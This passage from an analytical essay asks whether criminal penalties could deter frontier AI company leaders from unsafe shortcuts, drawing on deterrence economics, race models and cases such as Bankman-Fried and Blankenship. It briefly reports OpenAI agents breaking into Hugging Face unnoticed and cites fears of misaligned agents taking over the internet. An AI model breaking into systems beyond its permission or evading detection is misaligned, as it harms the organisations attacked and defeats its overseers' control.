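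FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March (Washington Examiner, *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order in June 2026 (ABI, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). It found that the evidence proved he had reassured customers while transferring billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to conceal it (AP, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the week of the ruling (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

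At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said he had weighed the consequences of getting caught, discounted by their probability, against the gain from getting away with it. This is almost exactly Becker's condition. If Kaplan was right, Bankman-Fried took the threat of prison into account and still decided that the fraud was worthwhile.

The charges carried up to 110 years in prison, so a longer maximum sentence could hardly have deterred him. He may have thought discovery unlikely, or expected to replace the money before anyone noticed. He may also have valued the possible gain so highly that even a substantial chance of prison seemed acceptable. The falsified records suggest that he knew what discovery would mean, but they don't show how likely he thought it was. His case also doesn't show how many other founders considered a similar fraud and decided against it.

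### What nobody has measured about AI leaders

There seem to be no published measurements of how the leaders of frontier AI companies feel about financial risk or prison, or how quickly they discount the future, and their investments are hard to interpret. Anthropic's founders each sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the public offering, which left almost all their known wealth in one company. That looks like a taste for risk, but the lockup and their charitable pledges could also explain it, and a larger sale might have alarmed investors.

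Their careers are not much better evidence. Outsiders hear far more about founders whose gambles succeeded than about equally bold people whose companies failed. After a long run of success, the winners may also have come to trust their own judgement too much.

Some of these leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they can't be completely complacent about harm. They might still underestimate the danger from their own models, just as the entrepreneurs in Cooper's study thought their own businesses safer than similar ones. This overconfidence would be fairly easy to detect. Leaders could record how often they expect a model to fail particular safety tests, and an outside evaluator could compare those estimates with the results. Their attitude to prison would be much harder to measure, since even an honest leader may have little idea how bad 10 years in a cell would be.

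## What if the leader acts from conviction, or to win a race?

A leader may take an unsafe shortcut without caring much about the money. Some leaders say they build AI to cure diseases, or to stop someone less responsible from building it first. A leader who believes that millions of lives depend on speed might not be deterred by a threat of prison that would stop someone who wants another billion dollars.

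### What the leaders say they believe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began his career as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to electricity. "Every few generations, a new technology changes everything," they write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

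The same people have warned that AI could kill on an enormous scale. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Elon Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at perhaps 10% or 20%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that could mean something short of mass death. Both men spoke at public events, so their figures are probably rough. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By September he feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

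AI company leaders continue building the technology partly because they expect others to build it anyway. Amodei argues that abstaining "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds similar reasoning among other leaders. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described democratic, American-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

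These statements are also good for business, so they are imperfect evidence of motive. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader can sincerely want both to cure diseases and to be rich, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributes.

### When the gain goes to other people

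The founders who have pledged most of their shares to charity could be harder to deter than their wealth alone would suggest, because each further billion they give away may do nearly as much good as the last. Their break-even probability of prison for a $10 billion gain would then be closer to 67%, the figure under linear utility, than to 8%, the figure under logarithmic utility.

Some leaders may care more about the technology's benefits than about any donation. Suppose a leader believes that skipping three months of tests has a 1% chance of bringing cures that save 10 million lives a year three months sooner. By that estimate, the shortcut would save 25,000 lives on average. Whether prison could outweigh this depends on what the leader would sacrifice for strangers. A leader who would serve 20 years only to save at least a million people would break even at a 2.5% chance of serving that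 sentence. If saving 50,000 people were enough, the break-even chance would be 50%. If 20,000 were enough, the leader would take the shortcut even if prison were certain.

But a leader who counts lives this way must also count the lives the shortcut puts at risk. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 in 320,000 chance of killing everyone equals 25,000 deaths on average. If skipping the tests adds more risk than that, the leader should run them even if no law requires it. A consistent altruist who takes extinction seriously therefore has a strong reason to be careful, unless going first would make the world safer.

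Many leaders may think it would. Tan's model has two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, and both suffer if it is not. The advantage of going first is:

π₁ × V − I + D × (π₁ − π₂)

Here V is the prize, I is the cost of deployment and D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each rival. The leader thinks their own system would be safe with probability π₁ and the rival's with probability π₂.

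Suppose V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the leader thinks both systems have a 70% chance of being safe, going first is worth 60. If the leader gives the rival's system only a 60% chance, going first is worth 160. If D is then raised to 10,000, it is worth 1,060. Tan calls the last part of the formula the "saviour premium". The worse such a leader thinks the catastrophe would be, the more they want to go first, and a prison sentence would have to outweigh this premium too. The rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one.

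Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this reasoning, which Tan attributes to him. By a "race to the top" he means showing that careful practices are possible, so that recruits and customers push other companies to copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that this approach works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to run its race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races.

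### Would someone who risks death fear prison?

Threatening prison may seem absurd when a leader keeps building AI while believing it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, including the leader. Most people would prefer twenty years in a cell to death.

However, the leader may think this danger exists whatever they do. If so, resigning would not make them safer, and their decision to stay is little evidence of how they would respond to the threat of prison, which they can avoid by obeying the law.

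The same distinction appears in Tan's formula. If both systems are equally likely to be safe, the term containing D disappears, because a catastrophe hurts the leader no matter who causes it. Doubling D from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore leaves the advantage of going first at 60. But an expected penalty that falls only on the person who deploys an unsafe system remains, and if it exceeds 60, the leader would rather wait. Tan has financial penalties in mind, such as a deposit a company forfeits if it deploys a model without a safety certificate. Prison would enter the comparison in the same way.

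A fixed risk of extinction also doesn't change the break-even probability, if the catastrophe would come before the leader could enjoy the money or go to prison. A 25% chance of dying first reduces both the value of the fortune and the expected harm of prison by a quarter. But it doesn't reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe, which is another reason a leader who thinks of themselves as a saviour is harder to deter than a greedy one.

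Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, so people are wrong to imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". A leader with this view can't treat the added danger from a shortcut as something that would have happened anyway. Even so, a leader could accept a small added danger and still want to avoid prison. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 percentage point increase in the risk of death shortens their life by 0.4 years on average, while a 10% chance of a 20-year sentence means an average of two years in prison.

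### Offenders who believe in a cause

Criminologists have studied offenders committed to a cause mainly by studying terrorism. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, examined six British measures between 1969 and 1992, including internment without trial, and estimated how the risk of a new attack changed after each one. The risk should have fallen if the measures deterred attacks, and risen if they angered people and brought in recruits, which the researchers call backlash.

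Three of the six measures were associated with a higher risk of attack and two had no apparent effect, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, was followed by a lower risk. The troops may have reduced attacks by making them physically difficult as well as by frightening the attackers. If so, the equivalent for AI would be an inspector who can stop a training run, rather than a longer prison sentence.

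In a 2005 study, Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero compared offenders with different motives by examining 1,101 attempted aircraft hijackings between 1931 and 2003. The measures they studied, including metal detectors and a Cuban crackdown on hijackers, made non-terrorist hijackings less likely but had no such effect on terrorist hijackings.

Unlike members of an armed group, who have already accepted that they may die or go to prison, an AI leader has a comfortable life and can keep pursuing the cause legally. British measures such as internment also fell on whole communities and gave many people a grievance, while a trial for skipping tests would fall on one executive. The trial could still produce some backlash if employees and investors saw it as political, or if the company moved its work to another country. But I wouldn't expect anything like the recruitment that followed heavy-handed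 policing in Belfast.

### When a penalty replaces a moral motive

A leader who already feels responsible for safety might become less careful if the law penalises carelessness. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals, then introduced a fine at six of the centres and left the other four as a comparison. Late arrivals rose significantly at the six centres and did not fall back after the fine ended.

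Gneezy and Rustichini argue that a penalty can change what people believe about their situation. Before the fine, parents did not know exactly what would happen if they were often late, and many probably felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting. They learned from the small fine that the cost of being late was modest. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a later replication project, describes the extra care as a commodity that parents could now buy.

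A frontier AI company might likewise treat the California law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as the price of a faster release. A prison sentence is much harder to mistake for a price, because it shows the leader that society condemns the act and nobody can budget for it. The study also concerned a small, frequent inconvenience, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a severe punishment for a rare decision.

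If a law lists exactly which tests a company must run, a conscientious leader who would otherwise have kept looking for problems might stop once the model had passed them all. The threat of prison would then deter illegal shortcuts but make the leader less careful about risks that the law doesn't mention.

### A race between two companies

Even a leader with strong moral motives may cut corners if a rival is about to win. Suppose companies A and B each choose between careful development and an unsafe shortcut. The table shows how much each leader values each outcome, with A's value first.

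| | B is careful | B takes the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 4, 15 |
| A takes the shortcut | 15, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 15 by taking the shortcut and 10 by being careful. If B takes the shortcut, A gets 6 by taking it too and 4 by being careful. The shortcut is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both leaders take it and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful.

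If both leaders face an expected penalty above 5 for taking a shortcut, each does best by being careful, whatever the other does. With a penalty of 6, for example, a leader whose rival is careful gets 10 for being careful and 9 for taking a shortcut. If the rival is reckless, the leader gets 4 for being careful and 0 for taking a shortcut. Both leaders therefore choose care and get 10 each, which is more than they got without the law, and nobody goes to prison.

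If the penalty is between 2 and 5, the most likely result is that one company takes the shortcut and the other is careful. At a penalty of 3, for example, the shortcut is worth 12 if the rival is careful, so taking it is still the better choice. If the rival also takes it, the shortcut is worth only 3, and being careful is better.

If the penalty of 6 applies only to A, A is careful and B takes the shortcut. A gets 4 and B gets 15. The law deters the one person it threatens, but the less careful company wins the race.

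A leader acting from conviction might value losing to a reckless rival at far less than 4, say −20. The penalty of 6 would still deter A when B is careful, but if B takes the shortcut, A would rather risk prison than lose. Only a penalty above 26 would deter A in every case. With a smaller penalty, A's choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to take the shortcut. A will be careful only if that chance is below about 5% with a penalty of 6, or about 48% with a penalty of 15. A severe penalty therefore makes up for some distrust, and so would inspections that let each leader see what the other is doing.

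### Hostility and falling behind

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in 2016. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

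If two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team sets its precaution equal to its lead divided by e, a measure of how bad the teams consider a rival's victory, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precaution, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the stronger team sets its precaution at only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.4 with the same lead, precaution rises to 0.5.

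Suppose this model also includes a penalty for taking less than full precaution. The stronger team will be fully careful only if the weaker one doesn't want to overtake it. If the lead is 0.2, the weaker team would have to cut its precaution to just under 0.8 to overtake, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.8. If e is 1, that team gets nothing by losing, so the expected penalty must be about 0.8 to deter it. If e is 0.4, it gets 0.6 by losing safely, so an expected penalty of 0.2 is enough. In this example, greater hatred of the rival makes the necessary penalty four times as large.

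Having more teams also makes disaster more likely in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that falling behind drives players towards unsafe development. Pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more each round. The race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round, but the winner also faced a risk of a setback. The players had no employees to protect and no prison to fear, but the result fits the earlier argument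 that deterrence is weakest for a company that is losing.

### The November 2026 pacing proposals

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on the race on 30 November 2026. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

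In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman ask companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

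Both companies want rules that would also apply to their rivals, as the two-company example predicts. Each leader there prefers 10 to 6, but neither can reach 10 alone. Anthropic's voluntary delay is like one company being careful without knowing whether the other will follow.

Amodei's race to the top could reduce the penalty needed to deter both leaders. Suppose recruits and customers reward a careful company with 3 extra points. Being careful is then worth 13 against a careful rival and 7 against a reckless one. The shortcut is still worth 15 and 6, so the expected penalty only has to be above 2, rather than above 5, to deter both leaders. But this works only if recruits and customers can tell which company is careful.

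In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a law. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they slow down. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

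Suppose two companies start level with each other and with safety research. Racing at full speed would raise each company's profits by 10% a year, but safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development. If both companies slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year. Both would earn more on average by slowing down if racing carried an effective disaster risk above 5% a year. They might still race, because each could hope to gain by pulling ahead of the other.

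This conflicts with Tan's conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. The models differ in what a company can achieve by waiting. In Tan's model, the rival is about to deploy, so the danger remains even if the company waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that slows down can reduce the danger and may lead its rival to slow down too. Leaders who think their rivals are watching and willing to slow down in response should be much easier to restrain, whether or not they face prison.

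Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found instead that teams are less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. But in their model, teams choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn. Frontier companies make new decisions every month, so I find Fudenberg and Koh's result more relevant. It supports Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside every company. Those evaluators could also collect the evidence a prosecutor would need.

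Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with a new AI law. But as with other company penalties, the leader would bear only part of the cost.

### Rivals abroad

An American prison sentence would do little to deter the head of a Chinese company. If B is in China and the law applies only to A, the result is again 4 for A and 15 for B. Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and a leader who believes this may see obeying a strict American law as dangerous in itself.

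How much American companies would lose by obeying the law depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei says that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Three months of tests would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. If a company can develop its next model while it tests the last one, the lead shrinks only once. A law that slowed development itself by a third would do more harm, because a nine-month lead would disappear after 27 months if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. Chinese companies might slow down too, since they may learn a good deal from American models, and American restrictions on chip exports could slow them further.

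Fear of a foreign rival also affects the officials who would enforce the law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Such officials would be unlikely to imprison the head of their country's leading AI company for moving too fast. The leader can anticipate this, so the expected penalty falls even if the maximum sentence is 20 years.

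An agreement between governments would change both problems. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead rival countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that loses a safe race still receives a payoff, which depends on the size of the winner's advantage. When that advantage is small, countries have little reason to risk a disaster to win.

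### A winner beyond the law

The hardest leader to deter would be one who expects winning the race to bring enough power to escape punishment. Such a leader would fear prison only if an illegal shortcut failed to win the race.

Suppose both companies face the expected penalty of 6, but A's leader sees a 20% chance that the shortcut will bring enough power to put them beyond the reach of any court. A's expected penalty then falls to 4.8, below the 5 needed to deter A. The leader may also value the power itself. If it would be worth another 100 points, a 20% chance of it adds 20 to the value of the shortcut. To deter A when B is careful, the original penalty would then have to exceed 31.

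Tan reaches a similar conclusion about financial penalties. If losing the race means losing everything, a company may rationally forfeit its deposit to gain total dominance. Sharing the winner's gains with the loser would reduce this temptation, because second place would then be worth something.

The leader could escape the law without overthrowing a government. A country that relied on one company's models to defend its networks might hesitate to put that company's leader on trial, and a friendly president could grant a pardon. Delay would also help, because a leader who expects to have decisive technology in two years may not worry about a trial that would take three.

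Governments could still stop a leader who expects to escape the law, because they control the police and can cut off a data centre's electricity. The leader would also need hundreds of employees, who might refuse to help or might alert the authorities. No leader of a frontier AI company appears to have said publicly that they expect to escape the law. Altman and Brockman say that people must keep control of the future, though a leader who did expect to escape would have every reason to say the same.

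## How likely is the head of a large company to go to prison?

Heads of large companies that break the law usually stay out of prison, even without decisive technology, because many things have to happen before a leader is imprisoned. Someone has to discover the offence. Prosecutors have to charge the leader as well as the company, and prove the mental state the law requires. A jury has to convict, and the conviction has to survive any appeal. The judge has to choose prison over probation or a fine, and the leader then has to serve the sentence.

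The p in Becker's condition is the product of these chances. Even if each of the six steps were 70% likely once the previous one had happened, the chance of prison would be about 12%.

### What happens when companies settle

American prosecutors often settle with a large company instead of convicting it. The company typically admits what it did, pays a fine and promises reforms. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) examined 306 such settlements between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 104 of them, or 34%. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers, and 26 were chief executives, so at most 8.5% of the settlements led to charges against a chief executive.

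Prosecutors convicted 308 of the 414 people, or 74%, mostly through guilty pleas. They lost 15% of the cases, which Garrett describes as far more than is typical in federal white-collar prosecutions. Another 40 had cases pending, had fled or were still abroad. Of those convicted, 42% were sentenced to jail, for an average of 40 months.

If chief executives fared like the other defendants, a chief executive went to jail in about 2.6% of settlements (8.5% × 74% × 42%), or one in 38. This figure understates the risk for a guilty chief executive, since many of the chief executives involved had probably committed no crime. But it also excludes undiscovered offences.

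Prosecutors may charge no individuals even when many people have died. General Motors settled a case about concealing defects that killed more than a hundred people, and no employee faced charges (Garrett, 2016, *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions*).

White-collar prosecutions have since become rarer. There were fewer in 2025 than in any year since at least 1986, according to *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026). *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (The Economist, 2026) counts 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026, which would make the year's total about half that of 20 years earlier. The latest monthly figure is 428, down 18% from June 2025 (TRAC, *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026*, 2026). The Justice Department has also lost a quarter of its lawyers (Wiggins, *US Department of Justice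 loses a quarter of its lawyers*, 2026).

Most of these cases don't involve the heads of large companies, so the fall is better evidence about prosecutors' priorities than about any one leader's risk. But the US Department of Justice says its specialist Fraud Section charged 265 defendants in 2025, over 10% more than the year before.

### Multiplying the chain

Suppose a law makes it a crime to release a model without certain tests, and a leader knowingly skips them. The percentages below are illustrative.

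| Step | Chance once the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone discovers the violation | 50% | 50% |
| Prosecutors charge the leader | 20% | 10% |
| They prove the required mental state | 80% | 8% |
| The jury convicts and any appeal fails | 90% | 7.2% |
| The judge imposes a prison sentence | 50% | 3.6% |
| The leader serves it | 90% | 3.2% |

The 20% chance of a charge is more than twice Garrett's maximum for chief executives, because this leader is guilty. The next two steps together come to 72%, close to Garrett's overall conviction rate. The chance of discovery is a guess. Many employees would know about missing tests, but a company may not know what its own models are doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted, according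 to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Whether a 3.2% chance of prison is enough depends heavily on the time served. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence through good behaviour, so the average sentence of 40 months that Garrett reports means a little under three years in prison. The next table shows the recalculated break-even probabilities for the leader with $20 billion and 40 years to live.

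| Gain from the shortcut | Logarithmic, 20 years served | Logarithmic, 3 years served | Linear, 3 years served | Constant relative risk aversion of 2, 3 years served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 6.4% | 63% | 0.003% |
| $2 billion | 1.9% | 12% | 121% | 0.005% |
| $10 billion | 7.7% | 51% | 444% | 0.02% |

Under logarithmic utility, a 3.2% chance of serving 20 years in prison outweighs a gain of $1 billion or $2 billion, but the same chance of serving three years outweighs neither. At that probability, the sentence would have to be about six years to outweigh $1 billion, about 12 to outweigh $2 billion, and 47 to outweigh $10 billion, which is longer than the leader has left to live.

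These break-even figures again count only lost spending, and adding confinement and disgrace would lower them. The result is also sensitive to how often prosecutors charge the guilty leaders they find out about. If they charged half, the chance of prison would rise to 8.1%, enough to outweigh a $1 billion gain even if the leader served three years.

### Proving what the leader knew

The 80% chance of proving the mental state assumes that the rule is clear and that the leader knew the company was breaking it. Today's law has few clear rules for AI, so prosecutors would usually find the mental state much harder to prove.

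The case against the website Backpage shows what kind of evidence can convict executives. Just Security recounts that Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two officers, including the chief executive, pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. By contrast, a general-purpose AI model has millions of lawful users, and its developer normally gives criminals no special help.

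The Justice Department has also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools without criminal intent generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is "technology neutral". Just Security calls AI developers' current risk of liability for directly causing harm "likely low". The risk would be higher for a leader who suppressed internal warnings or refused to add well-known safeguards.

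### Conviction without knowledge

American food and drug law largely removes the need to prove what an executive knew. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from the *Dotterweich* and *Park* cases, prosecutors can convict an executive who had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct a violation but didn't. John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was fined $250 after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses.

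Prison sentences under the doctrine are rare and short. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened as many as 56,000 people, according to National Law Review's *Petition to Supreme Court Denied for DeCosters (Strict Criminal Liability)* (2017). Investigators found rodent infestations, falsified records and the bribery of a government inspector. In their plea agreements, the two men acknowledged that they had the authority to prevent the contamination, but the agreements stipulated that they had not personally known about it, according to Midpage's *United States v. Austin DeCoster*.

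Each DeCoster received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the sentences two to one in 2016. *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* (Thomas and Fleder, 2016) calls the case one of the first in decades to examine the doctrine's limits. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal. But one judge argued in a separate opinion in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* that a court should not imprison an officer for a subordinate's acts unless the officer was at least negligent. A leader who had set up a reasonable testing programme might therefore avoid prison.

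A similar rule for AI would raise the mental-state step from 80% to 100%, and the chance of prison from 3.2% to 4.1%. But if sentences were three months instead of three years, the expected time in prison would fall from about 35 days to under four. Even if prosecutors charged every leader whose violation they discovered, the expected time would be only about 18 days. These averages would understate the short sentence's deterrent effect if most of the harm to a leader comes from the conviction itself and the first weeks in a cell.

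### Don Blankenship's year in prison

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the mine, and had earned $17.8 million the previous year.

Prosecutors had unusually good evidence about what Blankenship knew. He received production figures from the mine as often as every half hour, and had secretly recorded many of his own phone calls, some of which the jury heard. Prosecutors first convicted lower-ranking employees and worked their way up. In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. It acquitted him of the more serious charges, which concerned false statements to investors and regulators. He had faced up to 30 years in prison if convicted on every count.

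The judge imposed the full year and a $250,000 fine. Blankenship began serving the sentence in May 2016, six years after the explosion, and completed it a year later. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a six-year wait reduces the threat by about 44%.

The safety conspiracy was a conduct offence, so the jury did not have to decide whether Blankenship had caused the explosion. This made the case easier to prove, but the law treated the offence as minor. Several subordinates received longer sentences for other crimes. Massey's head of security at the mine got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents, and the president of another Massey subsidiary got 42 months.

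### Delegation, defence and flight

Blankenship followed his mines so closely that he could hardly deny knowing what happened in them. A leader who delegates more is harder to convict. For example, a chief executive might tell the head of testing that a model must be ready by Friday, without asking how. If the head of testing then skips a required evaluation and signs a report saying it was done, the deadline may be the only evidence a prosecutor finds against the chief executive.

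Prosecutors also depend on the company to tell them who did what. Companies usually conduct their own investigations before they settle, and senior executives may influence what those investigations find. Since 2015 the Justice Department has told companies they must identify everyone responsible to get credit for cooperating. Sally Yates, who wrote the policy, warned against accepting "the vice president in charge of going to jail". Garrett doubts that prosecutors can tell whether a company has identified everyone responsible.

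Rich defendants can also afford to contest every step of a prosecution. Companies often pay their executives' legal fees, at least until a conviction, so founders may get a first-rate defence without spending their own money. The defence can hire technical experts to argue that the missing test would have found nothing, a claim that a jury may find hard to judge.

Some defendants avoid trial by staying abroad. After the German engineering company Siemens settled a foreign bribery case, American prosecutors indicted eight people, but by 2015 none had been extradited. A billionaire can live comfortably in a country that doesn't extradite suspects to the United States. But the head of an AI company who fled would probably lose control of the business, because the data centres and most of the staff would stay behind.

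### Pardons for Trevor Milton and Changpeng Zhao

A presidential pardon can keep a convicted executive out of prison. Trevor Milton founded Nikola, an electric-truck company that was briefly worth more than Ford. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of defrauding investors by misleading them about the company's technology, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He remained free while he appealed, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before Milton had served any of the sentence.

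The pardon also ended an effort by prosecutors to make Milton repay shareholders about $680 million. He and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump said people had told him Milton was prosecuted for supporting him. Another wealthy defendant could reasonably conclude that political support is worth trying, though the donations don't prove that Milton bought the pardon.

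Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and had a fortune in the tens of billions of dollars. In November 2023 he left the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and travelled to the United States to plead guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave Zhao four months.

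Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The pardon cleared his conviction, but he had left prison more than a year earlier. Critics pointed to Binance's dealings with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. An Abu Dhabi fund had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a war on cryptocurrency.

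In the illustrative chain, a leader who expected a 50% chance of a pardon before prison would face a 1.8% chance of serving the sentence instead of 3.2%. Even with 20 years at stake, the 1.8% chance is just below the logarithmic break-even probability for a $2 billion gain. But presidents can pardon only federal crimes, so a friendly president could not keep a leader convicted in a state court out of prison.

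### Criminal investigations of AI companies

The clearest test of state power so far is in Florida, where Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy.

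Under Florida law, a person who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what prosecutors demanded, including OpenAI's policies on threats by users and charts naming its executives and senior managers. The demand for the charts suggests that prosecutors are looking for responsible individuals, but Uthmeier said he was not sure OpenAI was criminally liable.

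Florida sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June, while the criminal investigation was still open. In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which may mean he doubts that existing law is strong enough. Later that month he asked the civil court to restrict OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charge against OpenAI or any of its leaders appears to have followed.

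French prosecutors have named Elon Musk personally in an investigation into his social network, X. The Paris prosecutor's office began the investigation in 2025 and later added allegations about Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the suspected offences, which include complicity in distributing sexual images of children, distributing sexual deepfakes, and Holocaust denial. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. X denies wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a political attack.

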